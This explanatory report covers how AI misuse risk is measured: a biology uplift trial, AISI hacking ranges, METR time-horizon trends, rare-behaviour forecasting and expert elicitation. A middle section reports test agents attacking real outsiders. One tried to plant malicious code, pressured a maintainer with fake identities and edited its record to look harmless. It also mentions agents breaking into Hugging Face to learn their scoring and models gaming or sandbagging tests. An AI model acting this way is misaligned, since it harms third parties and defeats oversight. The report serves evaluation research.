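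Leading language models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, which has raised fears that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models help novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to have access to the internet only, and 77 to have access to the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

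The participants worked alone, with no protocols to follow, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who scored their samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of each group that completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group.

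The researchers found no statistically significant difference, but this null result does not show that the models gave no help. The counts are so small that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, the rate with AI could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 17 per cent.

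The trial turned out to be too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. They calculate that if AI doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have only a 36 per cent chance of finding a significant difference, and so a 64 per cent chance of missing it. If AI made no difference, the usual threshold for significance would produce a null result about 95 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore

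P(null result, if AI has no effect) / P(null result, if AI doubles the odds) ≈ 0.95 / 0.64 ≈ 1.5

A ratio this close to 1 should hardly change anyone's mind. The exact counts are somewhat stronger evidence than the null result alone, but a doubling is still well within the interval.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplied the success rate for a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means that, if the model's assumptions hold, the true figure has a 95 per cent probability of lying in that range. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5 per cent. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages they tracked. They chose the pooled analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one, although other versions of the model gave similar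 overall estimates.

The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful figure for a risk assessment. It shows that a tenfold effect is very unlikely for these models and users, but that a doubling is still possible. How much a doubling would matter depends partly on how many people would try, which the trial did not measure.

The trial could overstate or understate what novices can do with AI help. Participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, and each of those steps could stop a novice outside the trial. But they had only eight weeks and could not study between sessions. Many also made limited use of the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practised users might have got more help from the same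 models.

The result also depends on the models participants used. They started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in August. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, developers had released stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

A null result can quickly become outdated, as two experiments on hacking show. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial at the research organisation RAND that gave people up to eight hours and access to the leading chatbots of August 2025. The researchers found no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. The team later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent, running models from early 2026.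 It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking.

The second experiment had no control group, and the agent did the work itself instead of advising a person. That difference limits the comparison with biology. An agent can type commands but cannot handle a pipette, so the laboratory result may become outdated more slowly than the hacking result did.

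### The 32-step network range

AISI built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to test whether a model can link many skills in one operation. The agent starts with a foothold in the network and needs 32 steps to take it over completely. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before.

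One complete run shows that a model can carry out the attack, but ten runs are too few to measure how reliably it does so. With 3 successes in 10, the 95 per cent interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 3 against 6 successes more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result also suggests an improvement, but the size of that improvement is uncertain.

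Even a low success rate can be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. With a 30 per cent chance per attempt and five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83 per cent

This assumes that failures have no consequences for the attacker, which was true on AISI's range because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. On a hospital's network, a clumsy first attempt might lead staff to lock the agent out before it could try again.

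AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has gained access to them. This finding applies better to a clinic running ten-year-old software than to a bank that patches its systems every week. AISI also ran several models against a staging copy of its own systems, which had the same defences and detection as the live version, and every model found weaknesses worth fixing. Such a copy is more realistic than a purpose-built test range and does not put the live systems at risk.

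### The runs on the live internet

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing exercises like The Last Ones on an existing range and a new one. It had turned off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The networks they were meant to attack were simulated, but some agents used the real internet to target outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Unlike OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face earlier that month, these agents did not have to escape a closed environment.

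| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, which the maintainer refused to do. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considers this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

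AISI found no resulting harm, so the attempt was a near miss as defined here. It also provides evidence about safeguards that could not come from a range without people. The code failed because a person was careful, and AISI judges that in several cases it failed only narrowly.

The table's figures of 21 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol are not reliable estimates of the models' underlying rates, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The absence of events in the other five models is also weak evidence that their rates are low. If each had about nine runs, an underlying rate as high as 28 per cent would be compatible with no events.

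AISI can only partly explain the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, much as OpenAI's agents had faced tasks they could not solve. But in other runs, agents went beyond their task despite having the instructions they needed. AISI had not thought it necessary to tell them to leave outsiders alone.

AISI also does not know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. If that belief caused the behaviour, the behaviour might be rarer in ordinary use, where fewer things look like a game. The belief would not have made the attempt any less dangerous for the maintainer, who was a real person.

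Tests on live systems can cause the harm they are supposed to help prevent. AISI now plans to limit internet access on its ranges and to monitor runs as they happen, but tighter limits reduce what such tests can reveal about an AI's behaviour towards outsiders.

### Contrived settings and saturated benchmarks

One objection to all these results is that the settings are contrived, since a hard puzzle, an open internet and no filters rarely occur together. Smaller choices in test design also affect results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test.

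An artificial setting is mainly a problem for estimates of how often something will happen. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes a partial remedy:

1. Researchers take real conversations with an earlier model and remove identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off before the model's reply and let the new model write the reply.
3. They count the harmful replies and state the rate they expect after release.
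4. Once people use the model, the researchers compare the forecast with what happens.

The method is hardest to apply to agents, because an agent's next step may depend on files or websites that have changed since the original conversation. Detecting rare behaviour is also difficult because it requires so many replies. By the rule of three, researchers would need about 30 million to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing something that occurs once in 10 million.

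Some benchmarks have become saturated, meaning that the best systems solve nearly every task. AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks includes six that take experts at least eight hours, and the newer Mythos Preview solves all six on every attempt. The set can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, but the scores still establish a minimum level of skill.

AISI wants tests with active defenders, as do Sperisen and colleagues, who add that testing only attacks leaves out the help AI gives defenders. Tests with defenders are more expensive to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

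### Ability and behaviour that tests miss

Weak prompting or a small computing budget can hide what a model can do. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and researchers have to limit how many a model may use. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its shorter set, which keeps results comparable over time but, as it acknowledges, understates what the models can do. On The Last Ones range, it allows up to 100 million, and performance was still improving at that limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which examines how such budgets affect results, scores the same range by nine milestones, so an attempt that runs out of tokens halfway counts as partial progress instead of a failure.

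How hard testers should push a model depends on which users the test is meant to represent. In the laboratory trial, no participant used more than 1.4 million tokens over eight weeks, less than AISI allows for a single short task. A well-funded attacker could use far more than AISI does. Estimating the worst case therefore requires the strongest prompting and tools available, while estimating typical misuse requires testing with ordinary users. Readers need to know the token budget to interpret a failure.

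Models that recognise a test may also hide what they can do, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. But a model cannot fake a skill it lacks, so success on a test is better evidence of what it can do than failure is. The main exception is when a model cheats, for example by looking up an answer it was meant to work out. Models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in tests, though researchers can catch some cases by reading the record of the run as well as the score.

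Tests of propensity can give misleading results in either direction if the agent recognizes that it is being tested. It might behave well because it suspects that somebody is watching, or break rules because it thinks nothing is at stake. Replaying real conversations should help, since they look more like ordinary use than a purpose-written test does.

### Developers that test their own products

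Developers run many of the tests on their own models and have a commercial reason to finish quickly. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. They also find that outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, partly because no standard external audit exists.

This is a good reason to be wary when a developer says its model is safe. It applies less when a developer reports a dangerous capability and then pays for extra safeguards, although companies may also like to advertise how powerful their models are. Developers have useful knowledge too. Outside red teams may notice things that a company's own staff overlook, but they often have limited access to the model.

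A test's procedure can offer some protection against a funder's influence. The laboratory trial received money from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that also had a representative on the advisory board. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure before the work began and scored the samples blind. A developer could adopt the same rules, or publish a forecast of its model's misbehaviour that others can check after release.

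Independence does not guarantee a well-run test either. AISI has no product to sell, yet it used faulty prompts and, by its own account, was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. It plans to have METR review the incident independently.

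## Extrapolating from trends and past cases

A test covers only the systems that exist when it is run. A hospital planning next year's defences also needs to know what agents will be able to do by then, and how they will behave with millions of users instead of a few testers. Extrapolation, which means extending a pattern beyond the range in which it was measured, can help with both. Analysts extrapolate from the past to the future, from small scale to large, and from one kind of case to another, and each inference depends on something staying constant.

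| Inference | Example | What must stay constant |
|---|---|---|
| Along time | From the tasks that agents completed in past years to those they will complete next year | The forces behind progress, and the way researchers measure it |
| Along scale | From 1,000 test queries to a million real ones | The model, and the mix of queries that people send |
| Across kinds | From past technologies to AI | The causes that produced the outcome in the past cases |

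Most published AI trends track capability, such as the length of task an agent can complete. A harm trend would track something like the number of hospitals that AI agents shut down each year. That number also depends on what attackers and defenders do, so it could fall while capability rises.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known capability trend comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs.

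METR calculates the horizon as follows:

1. It collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically. The current set has 228, from one second to more than 20 hours long.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no such time for a task, a researcher estimates one.
3. The agent attempts each task several times.
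4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t the length of the task and h the 50 per cent horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the formula gives one half.

A task's length is only a rough guide to its difficulty. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

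To find a doubling time, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential curve. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line:

log₂ h = a + (release date)/D

Here a is a constant and D is the doubling time, which can be roughly estimated from two models. In the figures METR (2026) published in January, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) has one of 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings, in about 32 months, which gives a doubling time of about 150 days. METR's line through all the leading models since 2023 is somewhat steeper, with a doubling time of 131 days.

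### From 12 hours to next year

The doubling time depends on where the line starts. METR's January figures give 196.5 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. One year later, the leading horizon would be

12 × 2^(365/D) hours

| Doubling time | February 2027 | February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 43 hours | 158 hours |
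| 131 days | 83 hours | 571 hours |
| 89 days | 206 hours | about 3,500 hours |

The projections for 2027 range from one to five 40-hour weeks of work, and by 2028 the longest is 22 times the shortest. A trend line starting in 2024 reflects current conditions better than one starting in 2019, which includes many models from a time when developers trained them differently, but it has fewer points, so each new model can move it more. The long-run trend did badly in one early check. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that relied mainly on that trend and put the leading horizon at 24 hours by the end of 2026. About a month after that forecast, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours.

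METR published a new version of its measurements in November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months (about 110 days). Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6. Over that time, the three doubling times in the table would have given horizons of 25, 37 and 63 hours. A 40-hour week is closest to the middle figure, but METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the old and new horizons are not strictly comparable.

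METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted METR's data up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It also considered an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it levels off. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence that growth will continue at the same pace.

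Some evidence suggests that what drives the trend has already changed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. If that is right, a line fitted to the years before 2025 will underestimate progress, at least at Anthropic. A shortage of chips or money could make it overestimate progress instead.

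### Why horizons above 16 hours became unreliable

In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, none would take more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours.

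With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis have large effects. In March, METR (2026) examined several of them:

- METR had made a mistake in fitting its curves. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.
- Without the tasks that are publicly available, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the drop came from high scores on a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
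- METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the imaginary model was better than the real one. Occasional failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50 per cent later.
- People's times vary widely. About 80 per cent of single attempts fall within a factor of three of METR's best estimate of a task's true length. The tasks that look longest are probably overestimates, and correcting for this might lower the leading horizons by 30 per cent, although METR could not rule out anything from 0 to 60.

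The shortage of tasks had also caused problems at lower time horizons. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models' time horizons fell in 2025.

Some of these errors matter less for the trend than for the horizon. If METR had overestimated every horizon by a factor of two, the slope of the line would be unchanged, and models would reach each level one doubling time later than the line shows. But the errors were largest for the strongest models, which lie at one end of the line, so they affect its slope. Changing the tasks can also change the slope. In the January revision, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. Largely as a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

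### Benchmark tasks and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score them, they involve no other agents, and few of them penalize mistakes. He also considers METR's sample of people biased and too small.

METR accepts much of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it has looked for trends outside software. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in areas including self-driving and computer use. The horizons themselves differed widely between domains, so a 12-hour horizon in software does not imply a 12-hour horizon elsewhere.

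*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, also included tasks that require judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can more easily train models on work that a computer can check, so a trend in such work may overstate progress elsewhere.

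OpenAI has tracked what share of its own research tasks its agents complete without human help. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October 2026 this share rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. In October, OpenAI's agents therefore completed fewer than half of these real tasks without help, although Opus 4.6 would usually have completed tasks of the same length in METR's test in February.

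In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam takes data like these as proof that benchmark trends, and forecasts such as the AI 2027 scenario, greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. He adds that the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures support his claim about the current level, but the claim that the gap is widening is less certain. He relies on the tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. If METR's curve with a slope of β = 1 applied to OpenAI's tasks, the rise from 23 to 46 per cent would mean that the 50 per cent horizon had doubled about every 4.6 months. This is close to the pace METR found, although the slope is an assumption.

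### The UK trend in hacking skills

AISI measures time horizons for hacking tasks at 80 per cent reliability instead of 50. At that reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. The revision raised the implied growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year.

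AISI checked whether one unusual model explained the faster trend. When any single model was left out, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the trend predicted. The check showed that the fit to past models was stable, but a stable fit does not guarantee that the next model will follow the trend. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are part of a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

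It may be hard to find out with the same tasks, because the longest takes only 12 hours and the set is nearly saturated. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software data at 80 per cent reliability. The agreement makes it unlikely that rapid growth is peculiar to one set of tasks, although both sets consist of neat, self-contained problems.

Twice the horizon does not mean twice the success, let alone twice the harm. Take an attack that would need 20 hours of an expert's time, and an agent with a horizon of 12 hours. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of roughly β = 0.6, so the agent would succeed with a probability of

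1 / (1 + (20/12)^0.6) ≈ 0.42

Doubling the horizon to 24 hours raises the success rate from 42 to 53 per cent, assuming that the slope stays the same and real attacks resemble METR's tasks.

Harm need not rise in step with the success rate, because the number of attacks and the quality of defences can also change. AISI says its results do not show how well these skills would work against defended, real-world systems. Analysts who want to measure a trend in harm have to count successful attacks, so they face all the difficulties of using incident records.

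### From a thousand queries to a million

Even if a model never changes, more use can reveal behaviour that a small test missed. People send deployed models billions of queries a day, while a test set typically has hundreds or thousands. After a test with no bad replies, the rule of three gives an upper bound on how often they occur, but it counts every harmless reply the same, even though a query that the model refuses once may still have a small chance of producing dangerous instructions the next time.

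Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure that chance for every test query and call it the elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many replies. They can also calculate how probable one particular harmful text is, which is cheaper but further from what they want to know. The method then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample:

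1. Researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. They take the ten queries with the highest scores.
3. They fit a straight line between these scores and ln S, where S is the share of queries with at least that score: ln S = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the worst query among n, they extend the line to S = 1/n and convert the score back into a probability.

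The straight line depends on an assumption about the tail, meaning the few queries most likely to cause trouble. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, for which the line is approximately straight.

Suppose, for example, that the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴) of producing dangerous instructions, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance (10⁻³). The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied the exponent by three quarters, from −4 to −3. Under the Gumbel assumption, every further tenfold increase multiplies it by three quarters again.

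| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance that the worst query succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

A test of 1,000 queries would probably produce no dangerous replies, but the pattern in its near-failures suggests that a million queries would include one that produces a dangerous reply about once in 20 tries.

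Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time. For misuse, 86 per cent of forecasts were that accurate when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

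The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude across all settings, or a factor of about 50. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The method underestimated the worst query 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

These results hold only if the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. In the experiment they did, because the researchers drew both from one pool. Real users may send kinds of queries that no tester thought of, and the misuse tests did not include attackers who adapt after each refusal. An agent's surroundings can also change, as they did when OpenAI's agents came across a message board.

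The size of the extrapolation also matters. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts across up to three orders of magnitude, but extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six. A developer could reduce the gap by starting with a larger test. Even a perfect forecast would predict only the model's replies, and a harmful reply causes no injury unless someone manages to act on it.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

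Analysts can look for similar past events when neither a trend nor a tail of near-failures can give a probability, as with an event that would be the first of its kind. In reference class forecasting, they choose a set of comparable cases, work out how often the outcome occurred among them, and adjust this base rate for how the new case differs. The method works well for estimating things like the cost of a railway, because planners can look up many finished railways and their own plans tend to be optimistic.

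The reference class problem is that every case belongs to many classes. For example, 60-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners have different death rates, and one person can be all three. An insurer with enough data can look up the death rate of 60-year-old smokers who run marathons, but nobody can do the same for advanced AI.

The problem is severe when analysts ask whether humans will lose control of AI, meaning that AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. Suppose one analyst classes AI as a new technology. She lists 100 technologies, from the steam engine to the contraceptive pill, and finds none that took control of humanity's future. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 1/102, or about 1 per cent, that AI will do so.

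Her colleague treats advanced AI as the arrival of a more capable agent. His ten cases include modern humans spreading into Europe, where Neanderthals lived, and European empires reaching the Americas. If the less capable side lost control of its future in eight of them, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75 per cent. These numbers are invented, but real lists could differ just as much, because AI is both a technology that people build and, increasingly, something that acts towards goals.

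The strongest reason to prefer one reference class over another is that its cases share the causes of the outcome. People kept control of steam engines partly because a steam engine has no goals and cannot resist anyone who turns it off. The Neanderthals faced newcomers who pursued their own aims and whom they could not correct. Which class suits AI better depends on whether AI systems pursue aims that their operators reject, how far their abilities exceed people's, and whether people can still stop them. Researchers can collect evidence on all three questions. The attack on Hugging Face counts against treating agents like steam engines, because the agents broke into a company to find out how their work would be scored. But those agents had a narrow aim and OpenAI contained them, so they do not fit the colleague's class well either.

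Analysts should also set the rule for choosing cases before they look at the outcomes. The colleague's list probably includes too many famous conquests and leaves out arrivals that had little effect, such as the Norse settlement in Newfoundland. The first analyst's list has the opposite fault, because it includes technologies, such as the contraceptive pill, that could not take control of humanity's future. If only ten of her 100 technologies could spread or act without further human help, Laplace's rule gives 1/12, or about 8 per cent, instead of 1 per cent.

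The outcome needs an equally exact definition. People brought cane toads to Australia in 1935 to eat beetles and have never regained control of them. This case counts as a failure if the outcome is defined as losing control of something people released, but not if it is defined as losing control of humanity's future.

Analysts can also hide the outcomes of some cases and test which class predicts them better, although ten cases provide only weak evidence. Both lists also lack an important feature of AI. Developers design their models and can train, copy and inspect them, whereas Neanderthals did not design modern humans. The class of "more capable agents built by those they might displace" has no past members, so Laplace's rule gives only its starting value of one half.

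Averaging the two classes does not solve the problem, because the result depends mostly on the weights. With a weight of 20 per cent on the colleague's class, the combined estimate is about 16 per cent, and with equal weights it is 38 per cent. An analyst who reports such a figure should give the weights and the reasons for them.

Reference classes are more useful for single steps toward harm. Analysts can look up how long hospitals have taken to repair known weaknesses, or how soon criminals have adopted earlier hacking tools. These classes have many members, and the same kinds of institutions and people are still involved. But past attackers were people with limited time, so an analyst still has to ask whether an AI agent that can work on many targets at once has removed one of the causes that kept the old numbers low.

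## Expert elicitation

For some steps on the path to harm, analysts have no trend, test result or suitable class of past cases to use, so they have to ask specialists. Expert elicitation is a structured way to obtain and combine the specialists' estimates. Organisers impose a structure because, in an ordinary meeting, the most senior or confident person can pull everyone else's estimates towards their own.

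### How an elicitation runs

Murray and colleagues held a two-hour workshop with experts on the malware step in their model of a criminal attack. They wanted to know how likely a criminal group is to create and deploy its malware successfully with help from a language model. They gave the experts a baseline of 25 per cent for a group without such help, and five hacking puzzles of rising difficulty. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest the language model could solve.

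The workshop followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Including the preparation, an elicitation of this kind has seven steps:

1. The organisers choose experts who between them know every part of the question. For biological weapons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends biosecurity specialists, people who can judge how realistic an attack is, and biodefence practitioners who know which barriers would hold. Murray and colleagues invited 20 people, and seven stayed to the end.
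2. They define the question precisely enough for everyone to estimate the same quantity. This is harder than it sounds. Participants in the workshop asked how good the victim's defences were, and whether the model could solve the puzzle once or every time. Two experts misread the question, and the organisers had to drop their answers.
3. The experts practise on questions with known answers. Someone whose 90 per cent ranges contain the truth only half the time learns to make them wider. The workshop had time only for a short warm-up discussion.
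4. Each expert makes an estimate alone and writes down the reasons. The usual IDEA form asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess and the expert's confidence that the range contains the truth. Thinking about both extremes before the best guess helps to reduce overconfidence.
5. The experts see one another's estimates and discuss them, to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings. They do not have to agree.
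6. They revise their estimates. On the easiest puzzle, one expert moved from 75 to 30 per cent, after everyone else had started between 25 and 35.
7. The organisers combine the revised estimates mathematically.

Discussion can also reduce disagreement without making the estimates more accurate. Murray and colleagues split their experts into two groups. On the fourth puzzle, three experts in Group A started at 55, 40 and 60 per cent and ended at 60, 55 and 60. Two experts in Group B started at 35 and 32 and both ended at 33. Disagreement within each group nearly disappeared, but the gap between the group averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A had come to think that a model this skilled would greatly help criminals with little technical ability. Group B thought that success on neat puzzles was weak evidence about the messy work of building real malware. If the organisers had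 run only one group, they would have seen close agreement and probably trusted it too much.

### Delphi and Cooke's classical model

The Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, questions experts separately. A facilitator collects their estimates and reasons, circulates an anonymous summary, and asks for revised estimates, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. But answers usually count equally, so a habitually overconfident expert has as much influence as a careful one.

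Roger Cooke's classical model, which he set out in 1991, gives experts different weights. Along with the real questions, they answer "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not. For each one, an expert gives a value that she thinks the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a median, and a value it has a 95 per cent chance of falling below. These three values create four intervals, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. If N is the number of seed questions, pᵢ the expected shares and sᵢ the shares that actually occur, then

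calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

Here χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose two experts each answer 20 seed questions. For the first expert, 18 true answers fall inside her 90 per cent ranges, nine above her medians and nine below, with one more above her ranges and one below. She scores 1. For the second, 12 true answers fall inside his ranges, four above and four below, and he scores 0.006. Cooke multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, so that experts cannot do well simply by giving very wide ones. The second score usually varies only a few-fold between experts, so the overconfident expert would have almost no influence.

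Weighting experts differently does not always change the result much. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) re-examines a study in which 22 ice-sheet experts used Cooke's method to forecast sea-level rise. For 2050 with strong warming, the weighted median was close to the equal-weight median.

The main difficulty with AI is finding good seed questions. An organiser can ask hacking experts about last year's ransom payments, and skill at answering such questions plausibly carries over to predicting next year's payments. It is much less clear which questions with known answers would identify the people best at judging whether humans will lose control of AI.

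### Arithmetic and geometric means

Without seed questions, organisers usually take a simple average, but there is more than one kind. For n experts with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the arithmetic and geometric means are

A = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

G = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For the five final estimates on the fourth puzzle, these are

A = (60 + 55 + 60 + 33 + 33) / 5 = 48.2 per cent

G = (60 × 55 × 60 × 33 × 33)^(1/5) ≈ 46.4 per cent

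The difference is small because the highest estimate is less than twice the lowest, but estimates of rare disasters often differ by much more. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants gave a 20 per cent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical ones gave 0.12 per cent. Weighting the two groups equally gives an arithmetic mean of about 10 per cent and a geometric mean of about 1.5 per cent.

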